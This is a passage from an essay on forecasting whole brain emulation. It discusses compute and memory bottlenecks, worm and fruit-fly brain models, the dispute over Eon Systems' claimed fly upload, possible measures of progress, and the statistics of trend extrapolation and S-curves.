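Sandberg and Bostrom expect a tenfold error in the computing power needed for a given level to move the date by only about five years, but the levels differ from each other by much more than a factor of ten. In the printed figures, level 5 needs 10,000 times as much arithmetic as level 4, which is 13.3 doublings, or about 27 years if each doubling takes two years. If both of the corrections above are right, the ratio is only 100 and the delay is about 13 years.

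Most of the roadmap's workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. The roadmap's printed estimates of the computing power needed for these levels span a factor of ten million, or about 47 years of growth. Better data on the price of computing would hardly narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about biology.

Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million buys a thousand times as much hardware, a gain that would take about 20 years of progress on a fixed budget. On the cautious curve, this moves the published date for level 4 from 2042 to 2023. El Capitan passed 10^18 operations a second in 2024 and cost less than $1 billion, so the hardware for that version of level 4 arrived close to the published date.

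### Brain-sized simulations

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Eugene Izhikevich ran the first in 2005, simulating 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, his program regenerated the connections as needed instead of storing them. This works for wiring that follows a formula, but an emulation has to store the connections of one particular brain.

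In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the most advanced human-scale simulation that Asimov Press describes. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

The biological measurements behind the simulation were much coarser than its neuron count suggests. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which cannot show individual neurons, let alone synapses. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Restoring the missing synapses and running in real time, with the wiring still guessed, would take 600 to 1,200 times as much computing if the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of synapses. That is nine or ten doublings, which would take 20 to 22 years at 2.2 years each.

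In 2025 researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues note that biologists have measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many types of neuron in the mouse cortex. But the largest detailed map of mouse cortex covers only one cubic millimetre, so the researchers had to generate almost all the individual connections from statistical rules about which kinds of neurons tend to connect. The simulation had about 2,600 synapses per neuron, whereas software found more than 4,300 per neuron in the mapped sample.

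The Fugaku run had fewer neurons than one from 2006. That earlier model, run on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, had 22 million neurons with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, and took 99 minutes to simulate one second. It represented a generic sheet of cortical columns. A graph of neuron counts by year would show no progress between the two runs, even though the later one had more than twice as many synapses and was meant to represent a mouse's cortex.

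### Memory and the links between chips

The Fudan run was slow partly because large brain models do little arithmetic for each number they fetch, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A time-based program that reads the whole state of a human brain (1 to 3 petabytes) ten thousand times a second has to move at least 10^19 bytes per second. Asimov Press estimates that a human model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, and expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

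A model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, more than one chip has. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain at the lower of their two estimates, but it has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing the mouse model takes four to seven of these chips, and storing a human brain's state takes roughly 3,500 to 10,400. Each chip then has to send a signal to the others whenever one of its neurons fires.

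*Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) is a mathematical analysis of where brain simulations lose time. It covers current models and projects the requirements for future machines. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the analysis found that memory bandwidth and the delay in sending messages between processors were the two main bottlenecks in every type of model it covered, from point neurons to compartmental models.

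In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023), a Foresight Institute talk, Michael Andregg suggested that running a human brain might be easier than people assume if a model of its circuits is enough. He put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, if each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second and each spike takes 40 bits to label, the equipment needed to send every spike to 1,000 chips would cost about $34 million, a small part of the cost of a supercomputer. But adding network capacity doesn't make an individual message arrive sooner.

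The hardware trends that Zanichelli and colleagues cite also diverge. The last column applies each rate to the 120-fold speed-up the Fudan model would need to run in real time.

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Time to improve 120-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3 times | 1.3 years | 9 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| Bandwidth of links between chips | 1.4 times | 4.1 years | 28 years |

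A forecaster who projects operations per second could therefore be almost 20 years too early if the links between chips limit the model. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than operations per second. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

Chips designed for event-driven models avoid some of this traffic by keeping memory close to the processors and sending data only when neurons fire. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 1.3% as many neurons as a human brain has, with an average of only 111 synapses per simulated neuron.

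### Why enough hardware has not been enough

A single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Asimov Press. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so computers have been able to run a simple model of its nervous system for about forty years. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that computers could already run compartment models of snail, ant and fruit fly brains, but a wiring map of an adult fly's whole brain was not available until 2024.

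Even one simple model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of adjustable values, such as how strong each synapse is and how quickly the cell recovers after firing. Researchers have to set these values from experiments, and a faster computer won't correct a worm model whose values are wrong. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. In the Allen Institute article, Muir expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, and adds that even with vastly more computing, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do.

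Hardware could still be the limiting stage if an emulation needs much more detail than today's models have. For a level 7 emulation, which tracks proteins, the roadmap's estimate is a million times the theoretical peak of Colossus with its original 100,000 chips. At 2.2 years per doubling and a constant budget, closing that gap would take about 44 years, even if all the necessary biological measurements were already available.

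## From a brain map to a working model: the stage with no agreed measure

A fast enough computer can run a brain model only after someone has written the model's rules and filled in its values. A connectome supplies the connections and the number of synapses in each. It does not record how strongly each synapse acts, how readily each cell fires, which chemical signals reach a cell from neurons it has no synapse with, or how any of this changes when the animal learns. The structure-to-function problem is to work these out from the shapes, connections and molecules in a map.

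The missing information matters because the same wiring can behave in different ways. *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, cites Eve Marder's work on a small cluster of lobster neurons. She showed that neuromodulators can make one fixed network produce quite different activity. A modeller with only the cluster's wiring could not tell which activity to expect.

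### The worm, forty years after its map

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious test case because its 302 neurons have had a wiring map since 1986. The map listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Its makers combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it did not show the wiring of any individual. Zanichelli and colleagues report that even hermaphrodite worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections.

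Two researchers published a physical model of the worm's crawling in 1991, and others planned complete models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2005 a Japanese-led project, Virtual *C. elegans*, simulated the control of movement and used machine learning to guess the values nobody had measured. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began around 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to behaviour. Its virtual worm can crawl, but electrical recordings existed for only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the modellers inferred the properties of the rest from related channels in other animals. By 2018 signals still travelled only from the model's nervous system to its body, not back.

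BAAIWorm, published in 2024, closed that loop. The virtual worm senses a chemical, its nervous system responds, its 96 muscles move it through a simulated fluid, and the new position changes what it senses. It crawls towards the chemical in a realistic zigzag. Each neuron is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. But it has only 136 neurons, which is 45% of the worm's total and half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain".

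Most of BAAIWorm's values are also fitted or borrowed. The modellers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping them with cells of similar function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. Judging by the reported error, the correlation between two neurons in the model typically differs from the recorded one by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is loose, and it is not a prediction, because the modellers adjusted the synapses to produce it.

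Besides following a chemical, a living worm learns which smells go with food, searches in a set pattern when food disappears, prefers particular temperatures and sleeps. Zanichelli and colleagues do not describe a model that does all of this.

Experiments in living worms have shown one reason the wiring map was not enough. In 2023 Randi and colleagues switched on worm neurons with light while filming the rest of the head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to cells with no synapse to the neuron that released them, and some act within seconds. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes any of them.

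Several other measurements are missing. Nobody has recorded the electrical properties of most worm neurons, or the strength and timing of most synapses. Many maps show gap junctions incompletely. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, add that the existing data on wiring, molecules and activity are hard to combine because they come from different worms, and are too few to build a model of the whole animal. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, they propose collecting all three from the same animals. A separate proposal from 2023 would work out the input and output of every neuron. It estimates that this would take thousands of hours of experiments, but no budget has been published.

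A complete map of the worm's nervous system has existed for forty years without producing a complete model. That is a fair point for sceptics to raise, but researchers lacked the tools to do better for about half of that time. They first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and they did not publish a reliable way to tell all the neurons apart in a living worm until 2021. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm may also be unusually hard to model, because few of its neurons produce spikes and it relies heavily on signals outside its synapses.

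### A fly model with one adjustable number

The step from map to model was much faster for the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presented a working model of an adult fly's brain in the same year that the complete map was published. The model covers 127,400 neurons and treats each one as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" cell, a point neuron whose voltage rises with input and leaks away without it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike and resets.

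Two equations describe each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) ÷ T

dg/dt = −g ÷ τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The input from synapses, g, fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly, over about T = 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, then 1.8 milliseconds later the input g of each neuron it connects to jumps by

**number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts × (+1 or −1)**

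The sign is positive if the firing neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Under these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons in the model fire only when many spikes arrive close together.

The connectome supplied only part of this:

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
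|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software that predicts its neurotransmitter from the images |
| Resting voltage, threshold, delays and time constants | Earlier experiments and models, with one value for all neurons |
| Effect of one synapse (0.275 millivolts) | Tuned by Shiu and colleagues |
| Firing without any input | Assumed to be zero |
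| Gap junctions, neuropeptides, cell shape, learning | Left out |

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one of the model's values. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second produced about 80% of the maximum response in a motor neuron called MN9. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, when the fly tastes sugar.

They then compared the model with living flies. In the largest test, they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would make the proboscis lift. It predicted that 11 would. When the researchers switched on each type with light in real flies, 10 of those 11 lifted the proboscis, and so did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of the types don't lift the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time. A more informative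 result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do.

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiment. Without the large test, where the correct answer was usually "no", the figure falls to 84%. They report both numbers, and the lower one is the better guide to how well the model predicts.

Some of the successes were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not completely if the sugar was strong enough. Tests on living flies confirmed this, even though earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed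 this, although the synapse counts suggest that both groups would activate it. The antenna result is the more independent check, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned their one number on the feeding circuit.

MN9's response to sugar clearly depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only 1 out of 100 when the strengths were shuffled at random.

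The failures are also useful, since what the model leaves out may explain some of them. The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Phantom would not trigger feeding. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but that second neuron is already silent in the model. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone had the same effect as silencing Usnea. This suggests that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, a kind of signal missing from the worm models.

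One assumption mattered more than the tuned number. Changing the strength of a synapse by 30% in either direction lowered the overall accuracy only to between 85% and 88%. But about a quarter of the fly's neurons are predicted to use glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in flies, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons suppress feeding, and false positives in the large test rose from 1% to 16%. Biologists had to supply this assumption because the map does not show whether glutamate excites or inhibits a given neuron.

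Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used the map to fix the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант, the trained network matched neural activity from about 25 independent studies that the team had not used in training. Shiu and colleagues put the number of adjustable values in a model of this kind at 734, compared with one in their own model.

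Both models suggest that a map narrows the possibilities a great deal, but both cover parts of the brain where researchers already knew the inputs and outputs and could guess the task. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding for that reason, and warn that their model's firing rates are probably wrong even where its yes-or-no predictions are right. The model also has no hunger, no memory and no way to learn, so earlier feeding does not change its response to sugar.

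### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The company called this an upload in its announcements.

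Three days after the first announcement, Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had joined existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body, which exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. The brain is mainly the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues. It controls the body through a few of the more than one thousand descending neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord.

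| Part of the demonstration | From the brain map | Added by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Connections and numbers of synapses | Uniform cell values, predicted signs |
| Taste and touch | Which neurons receive the signal | How strongly a virtual stimulus activates them |
| Vision | Wiring of the visual model | Trained values, with little effect on behaviour so far |
| Steering and speed | Activity of a few descending neurons | A conversion into turning and speed, chosen by hand |
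| Movements of the legs | Nothing | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | Nothing | 87 joints, modelled from an X-ray scan of a fly |

Eon Systems compares the arrangement to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but people would expect a copy of a car to include the engine.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body already able to walk can hide almost any fault in the brain model, because the body's controllers turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the simulated fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wants to see whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

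Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, demonstrated the problem by connecting a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained a small network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked convincingly, although a real fly has more motor neurons for its leg muscles than the worm has neurons in total. A realistic walk is therefore no evidence that the right brain is producing it.

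In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the fly body the way Eon connected its model. Benjamin Cowley, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests the obvious control of replacing the connectome with random connections and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Shiu and colleagues had run a similar control on the brain model alone, and the response to sugar almost disappeared. Eon's account describes no such test of the brain model and body together. The same question applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which a trained walking controller has exactly the structure of the fly's connectome.

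Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He defended the announcement as an attempt to show that the field is exciting and no longer science fiction. In its technical account, the company also warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, was less forgiving. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him as saying he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

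According to Троицкий вариант, Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on how it joined the parts by the autumn of 2026. The newspaper also traced two accuracy figures that circulated with the video, 91% and 95%. The 91% is the share of successful predictions in the 2024 paper. The 95% appears only in Eon's announcements, though it may come from the test of 106 types of neuron, which gives the same percentage. Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one.

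So the demonstration does contain something from a fly's brain. The mapped wiring links dust on the antennae to the signal to groom, and sugar to the signal to eat. Shiu and colleagues had already tested both links in 2024, without a body. The walking was new, and the map contributed least to it.

### Does understanding grow as fast as data?

Long before the fly was mapped, critics of Kurzweil had argued that this stage would be slow. In MIT Technology Review in 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described what they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, so better instruments do not make understanding accelerate. The neuroscientist David Linden argued in the same year that Kurzweil had confused data with insight.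 Linden agreed that biological data were growing exponentially, but thought that understanding grew only linearly.

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves in the same magazine. They had described every circuit in the brain as individually shaped by evolution and experience. Kurzweil replied with the argument he had used against Myers, that the small size of the genome implies that the brain's design is repetitive. He also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a report to the US president about a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000.

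The worm fits the complexity brake quite well. After the wiring was known, biologists found hundreds of chemical signals that bypass it, and each discovery added to what a model might need. Boyden and Körding are optimistic about modelling the worm, but they make a point close to Linden's. The microchip led to the personal computer and then the internet, and each step produced exponential growth at the next, but they write that major discoveries in neuroscience "did not make the next leap exponentially easier".

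The fly is better evidence for Kurzweil's view. If every neuron needed its own theory, a model that gives all 127,400 the same rule should have failed badly, but it got 84% of the harder predictions right. That result depended on decades of experiments on feeding and grooming, from which Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons detect sugar, which motor neuron to watch and what glutamate probably does. Neither fly model is designed to represent what an individual fly has learned, which an emulation of that fly would need.

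Neither side has measured the growth it describes. Linden's claim of linear growth needs a unit of insight as much as Kurzweil's claim of exponential growth does. The fly model followed its map far sooner than the worm models followed theirs, but this doesn't settle the question because the two teams worked decades apart, with different tools and different neurons. Kurzweil's software example had an exact growth factor because the planning problem stayed the same for fifteen years while people timed how long it took to solve. Neuroscientists would need a similarly fixed problem to measure growth in their own field.

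### What could serve as a unit

One candidate measure is a score like the one used by Zanichelli and colleagues, who rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Repeating the exercise every few years would show whether models were improving, but it would not give a doubling time, because a model that scores 2 is not twice as good as one that scores 1.

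How well a model predicts neural activity can be measured. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and tested how well they could continue recordings left out of training. The best predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. For the network that improved most with more data, each doubling of the training data divided the error by about 1.57. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

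Their figure can be reconstructed. Going from 20 steps to 180 is a factor of nine, and dividing the error by nine takes log(9) ÷ log(1.57), or about 4.9, doublings of the data, which means about 29 times as much data. So the estimate seems to assume that an error nine times smaller allows predictions nine times longer, which nobody has tested. If that holds, and if laboratories doubled their worm recordings every two years, two-minute predictions would be about ten years away. The two-year doubling time is invented, because the study relates accuracy to the amount of data, not to time.

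This is still the closest thing to a growth law for this stage. But the networks also ignore the wiring and don't model senses or behaviour, so they are simulations rather than emulations. They could become excellent at predicting how a recording continues without anyone learning how to work out a neuron's behaviour from a brain map.

ZAPBench, a benchmark from 2025, applies the same kind of test to a larval zebrafish. It contains about two hours of activity from some 70,000 neurons, filmed about once a second while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. Models train on most of the recording from eight of these. They then predict the rest, along with activity during the ninth, which is left out of training. The score is the average absolute difference between the neurons' predicted and recorded brightness, so lower is better.

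In the first results, a model that works directly on the film was more accurate than models that work on each neuron's extracted signal when both were given only a short stretch of preceding activity. With a longer stretch, the two kinds were about equally accurate. For the unseen ninth display, the film model generalised better when predicting one step ahead than over longer periods. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

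ZAPBench provides the fixed problem that the field lacked. The same fish will also have a connectome, so researchers will be able to test how much knowing the wiring improves the score, which would directly measure progress on the structure-to-function problem. But the first scores date from 2025, so there is no trend yet, only a starting value. ZAPBench also needs a target, such as the difference between two recordings of the same fish under the same conditions, which someone would have to measure.

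Researchers can also count the pairs of neurons for which they have stimulated one and recorded the other's response. A worm with 300 neurons has about 90,000 ordered pairs, so Randi and colleagues' 23,433 cover roughly a quarter, two doublings short of the total. A fly has nearly 20 billion pairs, but Pospisil and colleagues (2024) note that only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. If only connected pairs matter, about two million measurements would be enough. The worm results make that assumption doubtful, since signals often reached neurons by routes other than a direct synapse. Counting pairs also measures how much data researchers have collected, which Linden said was not the same as understanding.

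A better unit would be the share of stimulation experiments that a model predicts wrongly, because an error rate can halve repeatedly. The fly model's error rate on the harder tests was 16%, so reaching 1% would take four halvings. But the rate depends on which tests are included. Adding the 106 types of neuron, most of which have no effect on the proboscis, lowers it from 16% to 9%, almost a halving, with no change to the model. A forecaster would need to test each new model on the same list of experiments, and so far there is only one model and one list.

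Most people would find behaviour in new situations a convincing measure. Software has sorted the movements of adult flies into more than 100 distinct states, so one could count how many a virtual fly reproduces. But as the digital sphinx showed, that count means little if the body has been trained to perform the behaviours. A stricter test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in living flies, and check whether both lose the same behaviour.

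The last candidate for a measure is reading a memory from a brain map. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group connected with the Brain Preservation Foundation, offers $100,000 to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. This is closer to what an emulation of a person needs than anything researchers have attempted with the worm and fly models, because it would show that the effects of learning are visible in preserved tissue. The prize is nearly useless as a measure of progress, since it is either won or not. Researchers could create a graded measure by counting how many of an animal's trained associations someone could read from its brain without having seen the training.

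None of these measures has been used for long enough to give a rate. The worm models of 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2024 cover more than thirty years, but their builders tested them on different things, so nobody can draw a curve through them. The easiest way to start a comparable series might be to test every new fly model against the same list of 164 predictions from Shiu and colleagues, beginning with a model built from the 2026 connectome.

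## How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Even if neuroscientists had agreed on a unit decades ago, and a forecaster knew the starting value, the average growth rate and the target, the date calculated from them could be wrong. Technologies don't improve by the same percentage every year, and a past average may not continue. Researchers have measured how wrong such dates tend to be for other technologies by extending old trends and comparing them with what happened next.

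### Checking old forecasts against later prices

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws of progress by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend only to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecast with the costs that followed.

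One of the six was the rule Kurzweil relies on, that cost falls exponentially with time. Nagy and colleagues call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted a steady doubling of the transistors on a chip. It ranked a close second among the six. It also worked for much more than computers, since the costs of chemicals and beer fell exponentially too, but more slowly.

The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used solar data ending in 2009 to predict that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. So the expected error grew from a factor of two after 11 years to about five after 21.

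Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked whether the size of such errors is itself predictable. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous six years of data. The errors grew with time almost exactly as a simple statistical model predicted, and a single formula fitted all 53 technologies after adjusting for how erratic each one's costs were.

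This is the best evidence that exponential extrapolation works, and it is strong. For most of these technologies, past trends do help predict future costs. Trends sometimes change suddenly, as the price of sequencing did. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks of this kind, but they weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Expert opinion is not obviously better than extrapolation. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

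The evidence has limits that matter for whole brain emulation. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Progress also appeared slightly slower than predicted at horizons beyond about 11 years. And all the tests were of cost forecasts for things people could already make, not of forecasts of when something would first be made.

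### The error on a date

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The random shocks have a standard deviation of K. If K is 0.2, in about two years out of three the cost ends up within roughly 20% of where the average change would have put it. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the next year's change starts from the new level rather than the old trend line.

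A forecaster takes the latest cost and extends the average change over the past m years for another τ years. Two errors build up. Each future year adds a shock with variance K², which makes τK² in all. The average change is also uncertain, because the forecaster estimated it from only m noisy years. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². Together they give

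**error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

For example, the estimated price of mapping a neuron fell 165-fold in 39 years, and it has to fall another 100-fold to reach one dollar. The natural logarithm of 165 is 5.11, so the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.131 a year. The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so at the same rate the price would reach one dollar in 4.61 / 0.131 = 35 years, which gives a central estimate of 2060.

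If K is 0.2, the error variance is 0.04 × (35 + 35²/39), or 2.66, and the standard deviation is 1.63. That is a factor of about five in price, so one standard deviation around a forecast of one dollar in 2060 runs from about 20 cents to five dollars. Dividing 1.63 by the yearly fall of 0.131 converts this to a standard deviation of about 12 years.

Adding and subtracting 12 years slightly misstates the range, because the forecast error grows with each further year. Applying the formula year by year instead gives about a one-in-six chance that the price will be at or below a dollar in 2050, and a five-in-six chance by 2077. The 95% range runs from about 2044 to 2111.

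Even with 39 years of history, nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the average rate. With only five years of history and the same K, the standard deviation would be 26 years.

The simple formula also understates the uncertainty a little. A technology that improves faster than average one year tends to do so the next year too, so the shocks partly accumulate instead of cancelling out. When Farmer and Lafond ignored this, they predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With their correction, the standard deviation in the example rises from 12 years to about 17.

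The uncertainty in a predicted date depends on how large the shocks are compared with the yearly improvement, so a large K doesn't always mean a vague date. The table uses the simple formula to estimate how long some of Farmer and Lafond's technologies would each take to become 100 times cheaper.

| Technology | Yearly changes in the record | Halving time | K | Years to a 100-fold fall | One standard deviation |
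|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | 17 months | 0.24 | 9 | 1.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 10 months | 0.83 | 5.5 | 2.8 years |
| Solar modules | 33 | 6.9 years | 0.15 | 46 | 16 years |
| Mapping a neuron | Two prices, 39 years apart | 5.3 years | 0.2 (assumed) | 35 | 12 years |

DNA sequencing had the most erratic price of all 53 technologies, but the price fell so fast that a forecaster could still date a 100-fold fall to within a few years. The price of solar modules fell much more steadily but much more slowly, and the same forecast for them is uncertain by 16 years. The price of mapping has so far behaved more like that of solar modules in this respect.

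### Why the mapping data cannot supply K

The value of 0.2 for K is an assumption. The real mapping costs cannot provide an estimate of K because they include only two prices. Two prices are enough to calculate the average rate of change, which depends only on the first and last prices. But K measures how much the yearly changes differ from their average, and two prices give only one change. Farmer and Lafond's formula for estimating K divides by the number of changes minus one, which here is zero.

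More prices would help only if they were for the same thing. Farmer and Lafond say that units which stay the same over time are hard to find even for ordinary goods, since products such as television sets change from one decade to the next. In brain mapping, the first price is for a worm and the latest is for a fish whose map is unfinished. If prices for a fly and a piece of mouse cortex were added, the scatter would reflect differences between the animals as well as uneven progress.

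One could instead borrow a value of K from the 53 technologies. Among them, faster improvement tends to go with larger shocks, and the average relationship gives a K of about 0.12 for something that improves as fast as neuron mapping has. The standard deviation would then be about 7 years. If mapping were as erratic as DNA sequencing without improving any faster, the standard deviation would be about 52 years and the date would be useless. The borrowed value is a reasonable default, but most of the technologies behind it are industrial products made in bulk, unlike connectomes.

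### Exponential curves and S-shaped ones

The random walk assumes that the average rate stays the same however far the technology has come. Many kinds of growth slow down as they approach a limit, as bacteria do when they fill a dish. The standard description is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

**S(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))**

M is the ceiling, α is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half of its ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the equation becomes

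S(t) ≈ M × e^(α(t − t₀))

This is exponential growth, so early data cannot locate the ceiling. If the ceiling M doubles and the halfway point t₀ moves later by one doubling time, the two changes cancel and the early curve is exactly the same. An observer can measure the quantity's size and growth rate, but any ceiling fits those measurements if the halfway point moves to match.

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower. If the number of neurons researchers can film at once had a ceiling of 100 million, today's count of one million would be only 1% below a pure exponential. No one could detect that gap, because results differ many times over from one study to another. If the count doubled every two years, the curve would look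 roughly exponential for another 13 years and then flatten, far short of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data to find out how much of an S-curve is needed to estimate its ceiling. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same rule but with 95% confidence. With less of the curve, the estimate quickly gets worse. In one example from *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle stages left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting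 methods, some people trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint.

Even this rule assumes that growth follows the logistic equation exactly. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) describes a family of S-shaped curves that grow as pure exponentials until they reach half of their ceiling. Four of them, with ceilings that differ tenfold, follow the same exponential until each nears its own ceiling. Someone with data from only the first half of such a curve would learn nothing about its ceiling.

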